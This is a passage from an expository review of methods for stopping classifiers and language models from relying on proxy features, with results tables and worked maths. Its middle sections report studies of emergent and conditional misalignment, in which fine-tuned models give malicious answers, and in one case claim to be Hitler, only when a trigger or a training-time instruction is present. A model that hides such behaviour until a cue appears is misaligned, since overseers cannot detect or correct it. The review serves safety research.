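The result for ResNet50 on skin images is impressive because the correction required no images of malignant tumours with bandages. Ahsan and colleagues attribute ResNet50's steady results on these images to units that clearly represent the bandage. AlexNet gained less on skin images, and reweighting did better on Waterbirds. The original training data included a few counterexamples, so these results don't show how much of the core feature would be left to use under complete correlation.

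*EvA* switches off connections instead of units. It learns how strongly each channel of a pretrained network indicates the proxy for each class, then erases the corresponding connections in the last layer. The reported relative gains over earlier methods are modest, 6.2% on the image benchmark BAR and 4.1% on Waterbirds. A version that uses no information about the proxy has a reported relative gain of 4.8% on Waterbirds, with far less computation.

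### A human editor and a perfectly correlated proxy

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested an edit to a classifier when the proxy, gender, predicted the label perfectly in the training data. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They built it on Pythia-70M, a small language model already trained on general text.

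Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features, and estimate how much each feature $f_i$ contributes to the classifier's performance. If $m$ measures performance, setting the feature to zero changes it by roughly $-f_i\,\partial m/\partial f_i$. The researchers averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and the feature's actual value to improve the estimate.
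2. Have a person inspect the important features, with examples of text that activate them and the words they make more likely.
3. Set every feature that the person considers irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the same biographies.

The first step found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "agreement with gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

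| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, steps 1–3 | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns also give the accuracy on people who broke the pattern, the female professors and male nurses. The original classifier was right for only about 25% of them, compared with about 99% of male professors and female nurses. SHIFT and retraining raised the 25% to about 91%, while the 99% fell to about 95%. The edited classifier was almost as good as one trained on real counterexamples.

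Retraining would not have helped the original classifier, because training on the biographies reinforces the use of both gender and profession. In the two-feature model, setting $x_2$ to zero changes each training step from a multiple of $(a, b)$ to a multiple of $(a, 0)$, so the same data now strengthen only the core feature.

SHIFT worked without counterexamples partly because it drew on text beyond the biographies. Pythia had learned from text in which gender and profession vary separately, and the researchers used such text to interpret its features. Someone who trains a classifier from scratch on the PadChest images has no comparable outside data.

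The edit also depends on features that people can understand. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version that used the model's own neurons because they could interpret almost none of those neurons. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to remove, accuracy on the worst group reached only 41.5%. The autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and inspecting their features would not reveal a proxy in that remainder.

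*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a further improvement on the biography task with autoencoders specialised for rarer concepts, which accounted for some of this remainder. But the features were selected by a search for those that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data, rather than by human judgement. The results therefore show what better autoencoders can separate, but not whether a person could have chosen the right features without that data.

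### Blocking the proxy during training

The corrector can also turn off the proxy before the model learns to use it. Suppose the model starts with $w_2 = 0$ and the corrector holds $x_2$ at zero throughout training. Then $w_2$ stays at zero, and the model has to fit the examples with the core feature. When the corrector restores $x_2$ after training, the model still ignores the proxy. If $w_2$ were already large, the same training would leave it large unless weight decay reduced it, and the model would use the proxy again once $x_2$ was restored.

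Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this idea to language models. It projects chosen directions out of the model's activations during fine-tuning. The proxy here is usually a trait of the training responses, such as insecure code, that accompanies a skill the developers want. If every response shows the trait and none is marked wrong for it, the training data contains no counterexamples.

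A small experiment suggests that the timing matters. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned language models on insecure code that came with warnings not to use it. The warnings did almost nothing to stop the models from learning the behaviour. The models wrote insecure code in 76.7% of the tests, compared with 83.3% after training on the code without warnings and 16.7% before fine-tuning.

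Enkhbayar then used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were unusually active when a model wrote insecure code. Setting four of them to zero while the model was generating text left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Fine-tuning with the identified features set to zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss on a standard programming test. Enkhbayar argues that the behaviour is spread over many features, so the others compensate when a few are missing during generation, while training with the features missing changes the weights themselves.

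This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one author, one behaviour and models with at most three billion parameters. Rates such as 76.7% and 83.3% match 23/30 and 25/30, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. The 0% rate is lower than the 16.7% measured before any fine-tuning, so the procedure must have done more than prevent the model from learning the new behaviour.

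### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In October 2025, two papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) described a method that requires no access to a model's activations. Both teams add an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training prompts, leave the responses unchanged and fine-tune the model. They then omit the instruction when they use the model.

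Tan and colleagues demonstrated this using maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When each training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals. Because every training response showed both habits, only the instruction distinguished the wanted habit from the unwanted one.

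The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. When the prompt asks for Spanish, the model already gives Spanish words a high probability, so they add little to the loss and produce little gradient toward speaking Spanish in general. The capitals still have a low probability, so the model learns to produce them.

Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. An instruction that relied on such an association prevented the model from learning the trait only if the model had already learned the association. An instruction's wording therefore matters because of what it leads the model to expect. Wichers and colleagues similarly found that the instructions that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked best, with correlations between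 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions produced the behaviour beforehand, so the comparison couldn't predict which would work.

In an appendix, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) also describes training a model to give answers that were both playful and brief. Asking for brief answers during training preserved almost all of the gain in playfulness and removed almost all of the gain in brevity. In some other combinations, a strong instruction pushed the trait below its original level.

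The two-feature model suggests a limit to this explanation. If the instruction temporarily raises the margin of every training example by strengthening the proxy, the training steps become smaller but still point along $(a, b)$. The model then learns less about both features, because both predict the same yes-or-no answer, and once the proxy explains that answer, nothing is left for the core feature to explain. Spanish and capitals are separate aspects of a response, so the instruction can account for one and leave the other to be learned. This separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, where the Spanish instruction also weakened the learning of capitals.

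Wichers and colleagues tested a more ordinary proxy, the mention of ambiance in restaurant reviews. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the reviews' sentiment from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data had the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training to give reviews about ambiance higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the proxy. Ambiance separates high scores from low ones but can't distinguish a 3 from a 4, so the model still had something to learn from the rest of the review. The same method might work less well on the PadChest task, where the view determines the whole answer.

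The instruction also has to describe the right proxy fairly precisely. In the restaurant task, vague instructions worked less well, and instructions about food or shoe size worked much worse. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model to confirm users' solutions to maths problems. The solutions were all correct, and the training made the model more likely to agree with wrong ones later. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but it was much less effective with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

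A general instruction sometimes works. Language models that learn to write insecure code can also start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions (emergent misalignment). Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this in three different settings by training with the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they linked the insecure code to a trigger phrase, the same instruction did much less. It worked only when they added that the model was malicious if the prompt contained an unusual token. Writing that addition takes less knowledge than naming the trigger, but someone must still suspect that a trigger exists.

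### Has the proxy gone, or is it only hidden?

A model trained with a fixed instruction might learn to behave badly only when a prompt resembles that instruction. Tan and colleagues saw a sign of this in their corrected models, which still gave malicious answers under some new prompts, such as one saying that the model writes insecure code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual format, and when asked for its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of responses. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten almost never claimed to be Hitler when tested without an instruction, but those seven did so almost every time when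 the training instruction was restored. Some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

The correction made the behaviour rarer in the standard test but more frequent in a situation the test left out. Results varied greatly between training runs, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the wording, since a different instruction caused fewer problems. The insecure-code models also gave malicious answers when told to be truth-seeking or honest, but the original model did not when given the same prompts.

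Adding harmless training data had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues mixed recipes for poisonous fish dishes with safe recipes for other food. The resulting models gave no malicious answers to ordinary questions. But when 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave a malicious answer to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7% of the time, and never did when the question mentioned a road trip instead. The safe recipes contained no fish, so they provided no counterexamples to what the model had learned about fish, just as clean data provided none in the two-feature model.

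The pattern also appeared when the harmless data were ordinary conversations and the harmful data were insecure code. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answers as Python strings. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. This reduced the rate of malicious answers under the Python instruction to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the instruction. Training on general good behaviour therefore helped, but did not fully replace examples of good behaviour in the situation where the problem had arisen.

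Training a model on its own responses also helped in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, using an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the lies, restoring the instruction produced malicious answers to 21.6% of the test questions. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, it did so for 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but not Qwen3-32B, so it can't replace testing with the cues present in training.

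## Can generated counterexamples replace real ones?

A corrector without counterexamples can try to make some. In the PadChest task, an image editor could make an AP picture of an enlarged heart look like a PA picture and keep the label "cardiomegaly". The view would then no longer predict the answer.

In the two-feature model, reversing the proxy turns the example $(a, b)$ with the answer $+1$ into $(a, -b)$ with the same answer. A training step on both examples changes the proxy's weight by

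$$\Delta w_2 = \eta b\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{aw_1+bw_2}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{aw_1-bw_2}}\right).$$

If $w_2$ is positive, the second fraction is larger, so $w_2$ falls. Clean data can't lower $w_2$, because an example with $x_2 = 0$ leaves it unchanged.

An editor can also change the core feature and leave the proxy unchanged, which gives $(-a, b)$. With its correct answer, $-1$, this is another counterexample to the proxy. But if the same input keeps the old answer by mistake, it becomes evidence against the core feature, and training on it strengthens the proxy.

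The training data can't determine which label is right, for the reason Lin and colleagues proved. Alavi gives a sharp version for two features. If any classifier's accuracy is measured on examples where the features disagree, first assuming that one feature is the core and then the other, the two accuracies always add up to 100%. Generated counterexamples therefore need information from outside the training data. It comes from the editor, which has to change the right thing, and the validator, which judges whether the edited input still has its original answer.

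### Editing an image until the answer flips

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) doesn't require anyone to name the proxy in advance. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. A generator changes a training image until the classifier switches to another answer.
2. A teacher compares the two images and decides whether the correct answer has really changed.
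3. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the two-feature model has weights $(1, 2)$ on the core feature and the proxy, so the example $(1, 2)$ scores 5. Lowering the proxy from 2 to just below $-0.5$ flips the answer, while flipping it with the core feature alone would require lowering that feature from 1 to below $-4$. A generator that prefers small, simple changes will therefore alter the proxy, and the teacher will detect that the core feature is still there. The more a classifier relies on a proxy, the easier it is to produce counterexamples this way.

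The researchers tested CFKD on five datasets:

- **Square** contains synthetic images in which the brightness of a small square is the core feature and the brightness of the background is the proxy.
- **Smiling** contains CelebA portraits with a copyright tag that is more visible on one class.
- **Blond** is the CelebA hair-colour task, with sex as the proxy.
- **Camelyon17** contains tissue samples that may show cancer, with the hospital's scanner and stains as the proxy.
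- **Follicles** contains 1,507 images of rat ovary tissue. The core feature is the number of cell layers around an egg cell and the proxy is the follicle's size, which points to the wrong class in 18% of the images.

On the first four, the researchers used 1,000 images and set the correlation strength to 0.96. The table gives average accuracy over the four groups, a less strict measure than worst-group accuracy. A classifier that used only the proxy would score 50%. RR-ClArC is a later relative of P-ClArC.

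| Dataset | Original classifier | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

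CFKD did best on four of the five. Bender and colleagues point out that it had no group labels, whereas the other correction methods in the table had perfect ones. But in most experiments CFKD had the advantage of an "oracle" teacher, a second network trained on a larger dataset without the artificial correlation. That dataset contained the combinations missing from the classifier's own data, so real counterexamples still contributed to the result through the teacher.

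The oracle may also have taught the classifier things unrelated to the proxy. CFKD improved accuracy even when the training data had no correlation between proxy and label. The researchers attribute this to other, unknown proxies, but an oracle trained on more data might be better at the task than a classifier trained on 1,000 images.

On Square and Smiling, CFKD still worked when the proxy and the label were completely correlated in the training images. Deep feature reweighting and RR-ClArC can't be used in that setting. CFKD's accuracy was very stable on Square and somewhat less stable on Smiling.

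Another experiment on Square, with a weaker correlation of 0.6, compared several teachers. A person and an automatic check of whether the edit had changed the part of the image containing the core feature both improved the classifier. The oracle improved it most. A teacher that chose at random reduced the classifier to chance accuracy, so the benefit came from the teacher's judgements, not from the extra images.

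The choice of generator matters as much. When CFKD used an older generator, ACE, it reached 79.4% on Smiling but stayed at 51.1% on Square. Bender and colleagues criticise earlier generators for favouring features that cover few pixels, among other faults. That would explain the difference, since the proxy in Smiling is a small copyright tag and the proxy in Square is a large background. If a generator can't change the proxy, the teacher never sees the false flips that would reveal it.

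CFKD also uses the teacher to decide when to stop. An ordinary validation set can share the training data's correlation, so CFKD instead measures what proportion of the flips on validation images the teacher accepts as genuine. This needs no group labels, but the teacher's mistakes then affect both training and the choice of model.

In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use no teacher. They find the regions of an image whose removal pushes the model towards a wrong class, fill them with blurred or averaged colours, and train on the result with the original label. This raised CLIP's accuracy by 5.70 points on ImageNet and 18.04 points on ImageNet-R, a variant that tests generalisation. They want the model to use more of the available evidence, such as a swan's wings as well as its head. But blanking out a proxy only produces clean data, so it doesn't reduce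 the proxy's weight.

### Testing an edit before training on it

Alavi's method, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), starts from a list of possible edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark. It applies each type of edit to images outside the training set and keeps the results that a validator accepts. It then measures how much each type changes the classifier's score and compares this with placebo edits, which shouldn't matter. An audit checks a sample of the edits that pass, and PEEL drops any type that changes the true answer too often. It then retrains the classifier on the edited images, with a penalty for answering differently before and after an edit, and repeats the process until no edit has more effect than a placebo.

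The placebo must use the same operation as the edit. Pasting in a new background can change the score even if the classifier ignores what the background shows, so the edit should be compared with pasting in another background of the same type. Alavi at first used simpler pixel changes as placebos, and the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 harmless edits. With same-operation placebos it confirmed none, although Alavi made this change only after seeing the problem.

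PEEL measures changes in the classifier's score rather than its answer because, when several proxies agree, reversing one may leave the others strong enough to keep the answer the same. In an experiment with eight proxies, a test based on changed answers found none of them in three of five runs, while the test based on scores found all eight.

### How removing one proxy can make another more harmful

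Alavi's theory covers linear classifiers with one core feature and any number of proxies. Each feature has a salience $s$. As in the two-feature model, this is the log-odds of being right for noisy features and the squared size for features that are always right in training. An edit "covers" a proxy if it makes the proxy's value random, and training on such edits reduces the proxy's weight to zero. An example whose core feature is intact then has the margin

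$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{aligned}} s_j - \sum_{\text{reversed}} s_j,$$

where both sums include only proxies that no edit covers. Aligned proxies point to the right answer and reversed ones to the wrong answer. The classifier is right exactly when $M$ is positive.

A classifier might rely on a core feature of salience 1 and two proxies of salience 1.5 and 2. On examples where the weaker proxy is aligned and the stronger one is reversed, the margin is $1 + 1.5 - 2 = 0.5$, so the classifier is right. If a corrector removes the weaker proxy, the margin becomes $1 - 2 = -1$, and the classifier gets the same examples wrong because the weaker proxy had been offsetting the stronger one. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

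The correction still helps in the worst case, when both proxies are reversed, by raising the margin from $1 - 1.5 - 2 = -2.5$ to $-1$. In this model, covering another proxy can lower the accuracy of a particular group, but it never lowers worst-group accuracy. A corrector doesn't have to cover every proxy, as long as the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the proxies that remain. In this example it has to cover both, because each proxy is more salient than the core feature.

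Photographs show the same pattern. Alavi built a version of Waterbirds with two proxies, the background and a watermark. Each group in the table has an intact bird and one reversed proxy.

| Proxies covered | Accuracy, watermark reversed | Accuracy, background reversed | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
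| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Covering either proxy made the classifier worse on images where only the other was reversed, although worst-group accuracy rose both times. The loss was much larger in the experiment with eight proxies. Covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were reversed. A corrector who tests only for the proxy they just removed would miss this loss.

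### How many wrong edits can training tolerate?

Validators sometimes accept an edit that has changed the core feature. Suppose the core feature is right with probability $p$ and a fraction $\delta$ of the accepted edits reverse it while keeping the old label. In the edited data, the core feature is then right with probability $p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$. Write $R$ for the combined log-odds of the uncovered proxies and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, $\sigma(R) = 1/(1+e^{-R})$. The core feature outweighs those proxies as long as $\delta$ stays below

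$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}.$$

For $p = 0.95$ and one remaining proxy that is right 80% of the time, $\sigma(R)$ is 0.8 and the tolerance is $0.15/0.9$, or about 0.17. At that rate, the edits reduce the core feature's reliability from 95% to 80%, the same as the proxy's. If no proxy remains, $R$ is 0, $\sigma(R)$ is 0.5, and the tolerance is 0.5. A validator can therefore make more mistakes when the edits cover more proxies.

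This formula assumes noisy features. If the features never err in training, a single wrongly accepted edit can be enough to ruin a classifier. Take a core feature $a$ and an uncovered proxy $b$. A correct example $(a, b)$ and a wrongly accepted edit $(-a, b)$ both have the label $+1$. Giving each a margin of at least 1 requires

$$bw_2 + aw_1 \geq 1 \quad \text{and} \quad bw_2 - aw_1 \geq 1.$$

The shortest weights that satisfy both are $(0, 1/b)$, which ignore the core feature. Adding a thousand more correct examples would not change this solution. When other proxies are covered, the proof also needs a correct edit in which those proxies have the opposite values.

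In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one such edit drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Weight decay prevents this by penalizing the large weights needed to fit a single odd example. One real counterexample to the remaining proxy would also restore some weight to the core feature.

Deep networks were less brittle than the theory implies, and their accuracy mostly fell gradually. But modest error rates still did harm. In the two-proxy Waterbirds task, with only the background covered, 5% wrong edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10%, but had not accounted for waterbirds being the rarer class, which reduces the tolerance to 3%. Alavi derived this correction after the prediction failed, so its fit to the results is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

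Automatic validators can be far worse than this. When Alavi trained a second network to propose edits, it learned to paint over the object itself, and a validator built on CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of those edits. An audit is meant to catch such failures, and in the Waterbirds task it rejected a deliberately bad edit that swapped in a bird of the other class. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it.

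An audit also makes it possible to put a limit on the classifier's error. Apart from an allowance for sampling, the error on correctly edited inputs is at most

$$\text{ordinary error} + \frac{c}{1-\delta},$$

where $c$ is the share of accepted edits that change the classifier's answer. An ordinary error of 2%, with $c = 4\%$ and $\delta = 20\%$, gives a limit of 7%. The proof assumes that the validator doesn't favour some kinds of input over others. The guarantee also says nothing about a proxy that none of the edits change.

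### Exact edits and generated edits

PEEL's results depend heavily on whether a program or an image generator makes the edits. Waterbirds images are composites, so a program can replace the background exactly. UrbanCars, which has both the background and a second object as proxies, also allows exact edits. Real data rarely do, so an image generator has to make the changes instead.

Alavi also tested a version that proposes its own edits. A vision–language model describes the images that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about and those it gets right with confidence, and a language model suggests edits based on the differences. With an "oracle library", the language model only chooses among the benchmark's exact edits, while with generated edits, a text-guided editor carries out the suggestion. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

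| Method | Waterbirds, two proxies | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| Best method with group labels | 89.6% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 80.1% | 44.1% |
| PEEL, edits listed by hand | 98.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| PEEL, oracle library | 98.0% | 93.5% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
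| PEEL, generated edits | 78.9% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |

With exact edits, PEEL did better than every method that used group labels. With generated edits, it beat ERM on five of the six benchmarks, but it beat the best group-label method only on the harder version of Spawrious, a dataset in which the location is the proxy. Wherever both kinds of edit were available, PEEL did much worse with generated edits than with exact ones. ShortcutProbe, which edits no images, did better than PEEL with generated edits on Waterbirds (85.6%), UrbanCars (88.5%) and CelebA (82.4%).

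The editor seems to be the main weakness. Where Alavi could check the generated edits against the true image parts, they almost never damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones changed the type of background. Most edited images still contained the proxy, so they weren't counterexamples. On CelebA, where the proxy is sex, the audit removed the edit that targeted sex directly in one run, leaving one about beards and an irrelevant one. In the other two runs, no edit passed the audit.

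Exact edits can also help when almost no real counterexamples exist. In a task with cats, dogs and four artificial proxies, ERM classified 99.2% of ordinary test images correctly but none in the worst group. PEEL raised worst-group accuracy to 71.3%, close to the roughly 73% that the core feature allows. The best group-label method reached only 43.6%, because the worst groups were nearly empty in training.

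Retraining only the last layer on the edited images gave just 19.0%. The network had been trained from scratch and apparently never developed the core feature. In the two-proxy Waterbirds task, which used a network already trained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer reached 95.7%. So even perfect counterexamples may require retraining the whole network if ordinary training didn't develop the core feature.

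The version that proposes its own edits starts from the classifier's mistakes or uncertain answers, and completely correlated data may offer few useful ones. No person audited any of the edits, and Alavi discloses that AI tools drafted the proofs and implemented the experiments.

### Editing the input when the model is in use

Edits can also help without any retraining. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, rewrite each test input so that it shows every possible value of a known proxy in turn. They then average the model's predictions:

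$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s\, M(\tau(x, s)).$$

Here $\tau(x, s)$ is the input edited to have proxy value $s$, $M$ is the model's predicted probability, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1.

In the two-feature model with weights $(1, 2)$, the misleading input $(1, -2)$ scores $-3$, which gives the answer $+1$ a probability of 0.05. Its edited partner $(1, 2)$ scores 5, which gives a probability of 0.99. The two probabilities average 0.52, so the answer is now correct. An input whose core feature is $-1$ gets an average of 0.48, whatever the value of its proxy feature. The averages rank the inputs correctly, but they are so close to 0.5 that the predictions carry almost no confidence.

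Matton and colleagues prove that fixed weights always preserve the best possible ranking under their assumptions. Changing the proxy then shifts the model's log-odds by the same amount for every input, namely

$$\lambda(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid y=1)}{P(s \mid y=0)}.$$

To also get well-calibrated probabilities, they try weighting each edited text by the probability the model assigns to it. They use checks on unlabelled test inputs to choose between these weights and equal ones.

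They tested the method on six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to judge whether a maths solution was correct, with a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion as the proxy. The other was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the proxy. In training, 95% of the incorrect solutions came with the opinion that they were incorrect, compared with 5% of the correct ones, and gender was equally informative. The table gives the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing would score 0.5.

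| Method | Test data | Maths | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | Proxy reversed | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Average over edits | Proxy reversed | 0.725 | 0.930 |
| Model trained on balanced data | Proxy reversed | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| No edits | Proxy as in training | 0.961 | 0.988 |
| Average over edits | Proxy as in training | 0.725 | 0.921 |

Averaging did about as well as training on balanced data, which contain real or edited counterexamples. Where the proxy still held, the unedited model did better because the proxy was useful there. The ranking for maths was good, but accuracy on the reversed data was modest at 59.7%, and only 51.9% with equal weights. Two of the three possible opinions appeared mainly with correct solutions in training, so weighting all three equally pushes every judgement towards "correct".

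The same method helped models that had received no special training. Their ranking score on reversed maths data rose from 0.113 to 0.609, which implies that they already tended to agree with the user's opinion. On occupations it rose only from 0.762 to 0.792.

Generating counterexamples requires knowing the proxy and all its values, and the editor must change nothing else. A simple rule could replace the opinions exactly, but for gender the researchers used one language model to make the edits and another to check them. The theory also assumes that every proxy value occurs with every answer in training. If the proxy and the answer are completely correlated, $\lambda(s)$ is infinite, and the edits can recover nothing else from a model that predicts perfectly from the proxy. The strongest correlation in the experiments was 95%.

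### Edited answers for training reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. If people tended to prefer longer or better-formatted answers, length and formatting can become proxies for quality, and the language model may learn to write that way.

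Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the core features, such as accuracy and relevance, because they reason that an answer has only a few of these but countless possible proxies. A language model lists the core features for a question, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. This is the $(-a, b)$ edit with its correct new label, and it doesn't require anyone to name a proxy.

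The rewriting can introduce a new proxy, for example if it makes answers longer as well as clearer. To counter this, Srivastava and colleagues attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Neither answer addresses that question, so the tie label trains the reward model not to favour either for its length or style.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the method improved average accuracy by up to 5.4%, and by up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. The missing information comes from the language model that lists the qualities and rewrites the answers. If that model mistakes length for thoroughness, a reward model trained on the edited pairs may learn to do the same.

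Edits can also guide training without becoming training examples. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) neutralises the formatting, wordiness or tone of a preferred answer, measures how much the reward model's preference changes, and gives less weight to pairs with a large change. On the hard part of another test, RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. The measurements have to be repeated during training, since weights calculated beforehand lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 38.5%.

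Reducing a pair's weight is a weaker correction than adding a counterexample. If the proxy and the core feature were completely correlated in the training data, it would only make the training steps smaller. It can help only if the remaining pairs favour the core feature more than the down-weighted pairs do.

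## Can correct or approved examples alone remove an unknown proxy?

Making counterexamples requires someone who can edit the proxy or judge the edits. A corrector who doesn't know what the proxy is may still have many correct examples, or examples on which the model's reasoning looks sound. Linguists have debated a similar problem for decades, because children learn what not to say even though adults rarely correct their grammar.

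### What a learner can infer from missing examples

English speakers say both "The door opened" and "I opened the door", but they say "The rabbit disappeared" and not "I disappeared the rabbit". Hsu and Griffiths, in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, explain that children hear mostly grammatical sentences and ignore the few corrections they get. A child who assumes that every such verb can be used in both kinds of sentence has a rule that is too general, and no grammatical sentence will contradict it. The rule "AP view means cardiomegaly" is also too general, because it wrongly covers healthy chests in the AP view, and no image in the PadChest training data contradicts it.

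In 1967, E. M. Gold proved that learning from correct examples alone can be impossible. Suppose a learner must be able to identify one infinite language and every finite language made up of some of its sentences. The learner hears only correct sentences, in any order and with repeats. If the learner decides after 500 sentences that the language is the infinite one, those sentences may be the whole language, and in that case nothing heard later will reveal the mistake. A learner who never decides on the infinite language fails when it is the true one. Some linguists concluded from this that children must be born with knowledge specific to language.

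The main reply is that Gold's learner assumes nothing about how speakers choose their sentences. If they draw them from the language itself, the absence of a sentence is weak evidence against it. Linguists call this indirect negative evidence. Suppose one rule covers 10 cases, another covers 100, and three examples fit both. If the examples are random draws from the true rule, each has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the broad one. The three together favour the narrow rule by

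$$\frac{(1/10)^3}{(1/100)^3} = 1{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

This preference for the smaller rule, called the size principle, grows exponentially with the number of examples, but it depends entirely on the assumption about sampling. If someone instead picks cases without regard to the rule and then labels them, the ratio stays at 1 to 1, because both rules predict the same labels for these three cases.

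Hsu and Griffiths tested both kinds of reasoning with an invented language of four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in the first word order, always correctly, and six times in the third, always incorrectly. It never appeared in the second, which was usually correct with the other verbs. A generative model, which estimates how often each kind of sentence occurs, rejected the missing combination. A discriminative model, which only predicts whether a given sentence is grammatical, accepted it, because the verb and the word order were each correct in most of the sentences where they appeared.

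The 22 human participants all saw the same sentences and learned which were grammatical. Some heard the grammatical ones from an adult speaker and the ungrammatical ones from a child, and they overwhelmingly rejected the missing combination. The others judged each sentence themselves and then got feedback, and most of them accepted it. But the first group also rejected some correct sentences. For a verb that was correct in two word orders, they accepted those orders only 68% and 72% of the time, while the second group always accepted them.

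Both groups had seen ungrammatical sentences, so this wasn't a pure test of learning without them. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2016) also reports two more experiments with similar results, and a control in which the stricter group saw no ungrammatical sentences. In that control, the groups differed in the same direction, but the difference was only marginally significant.

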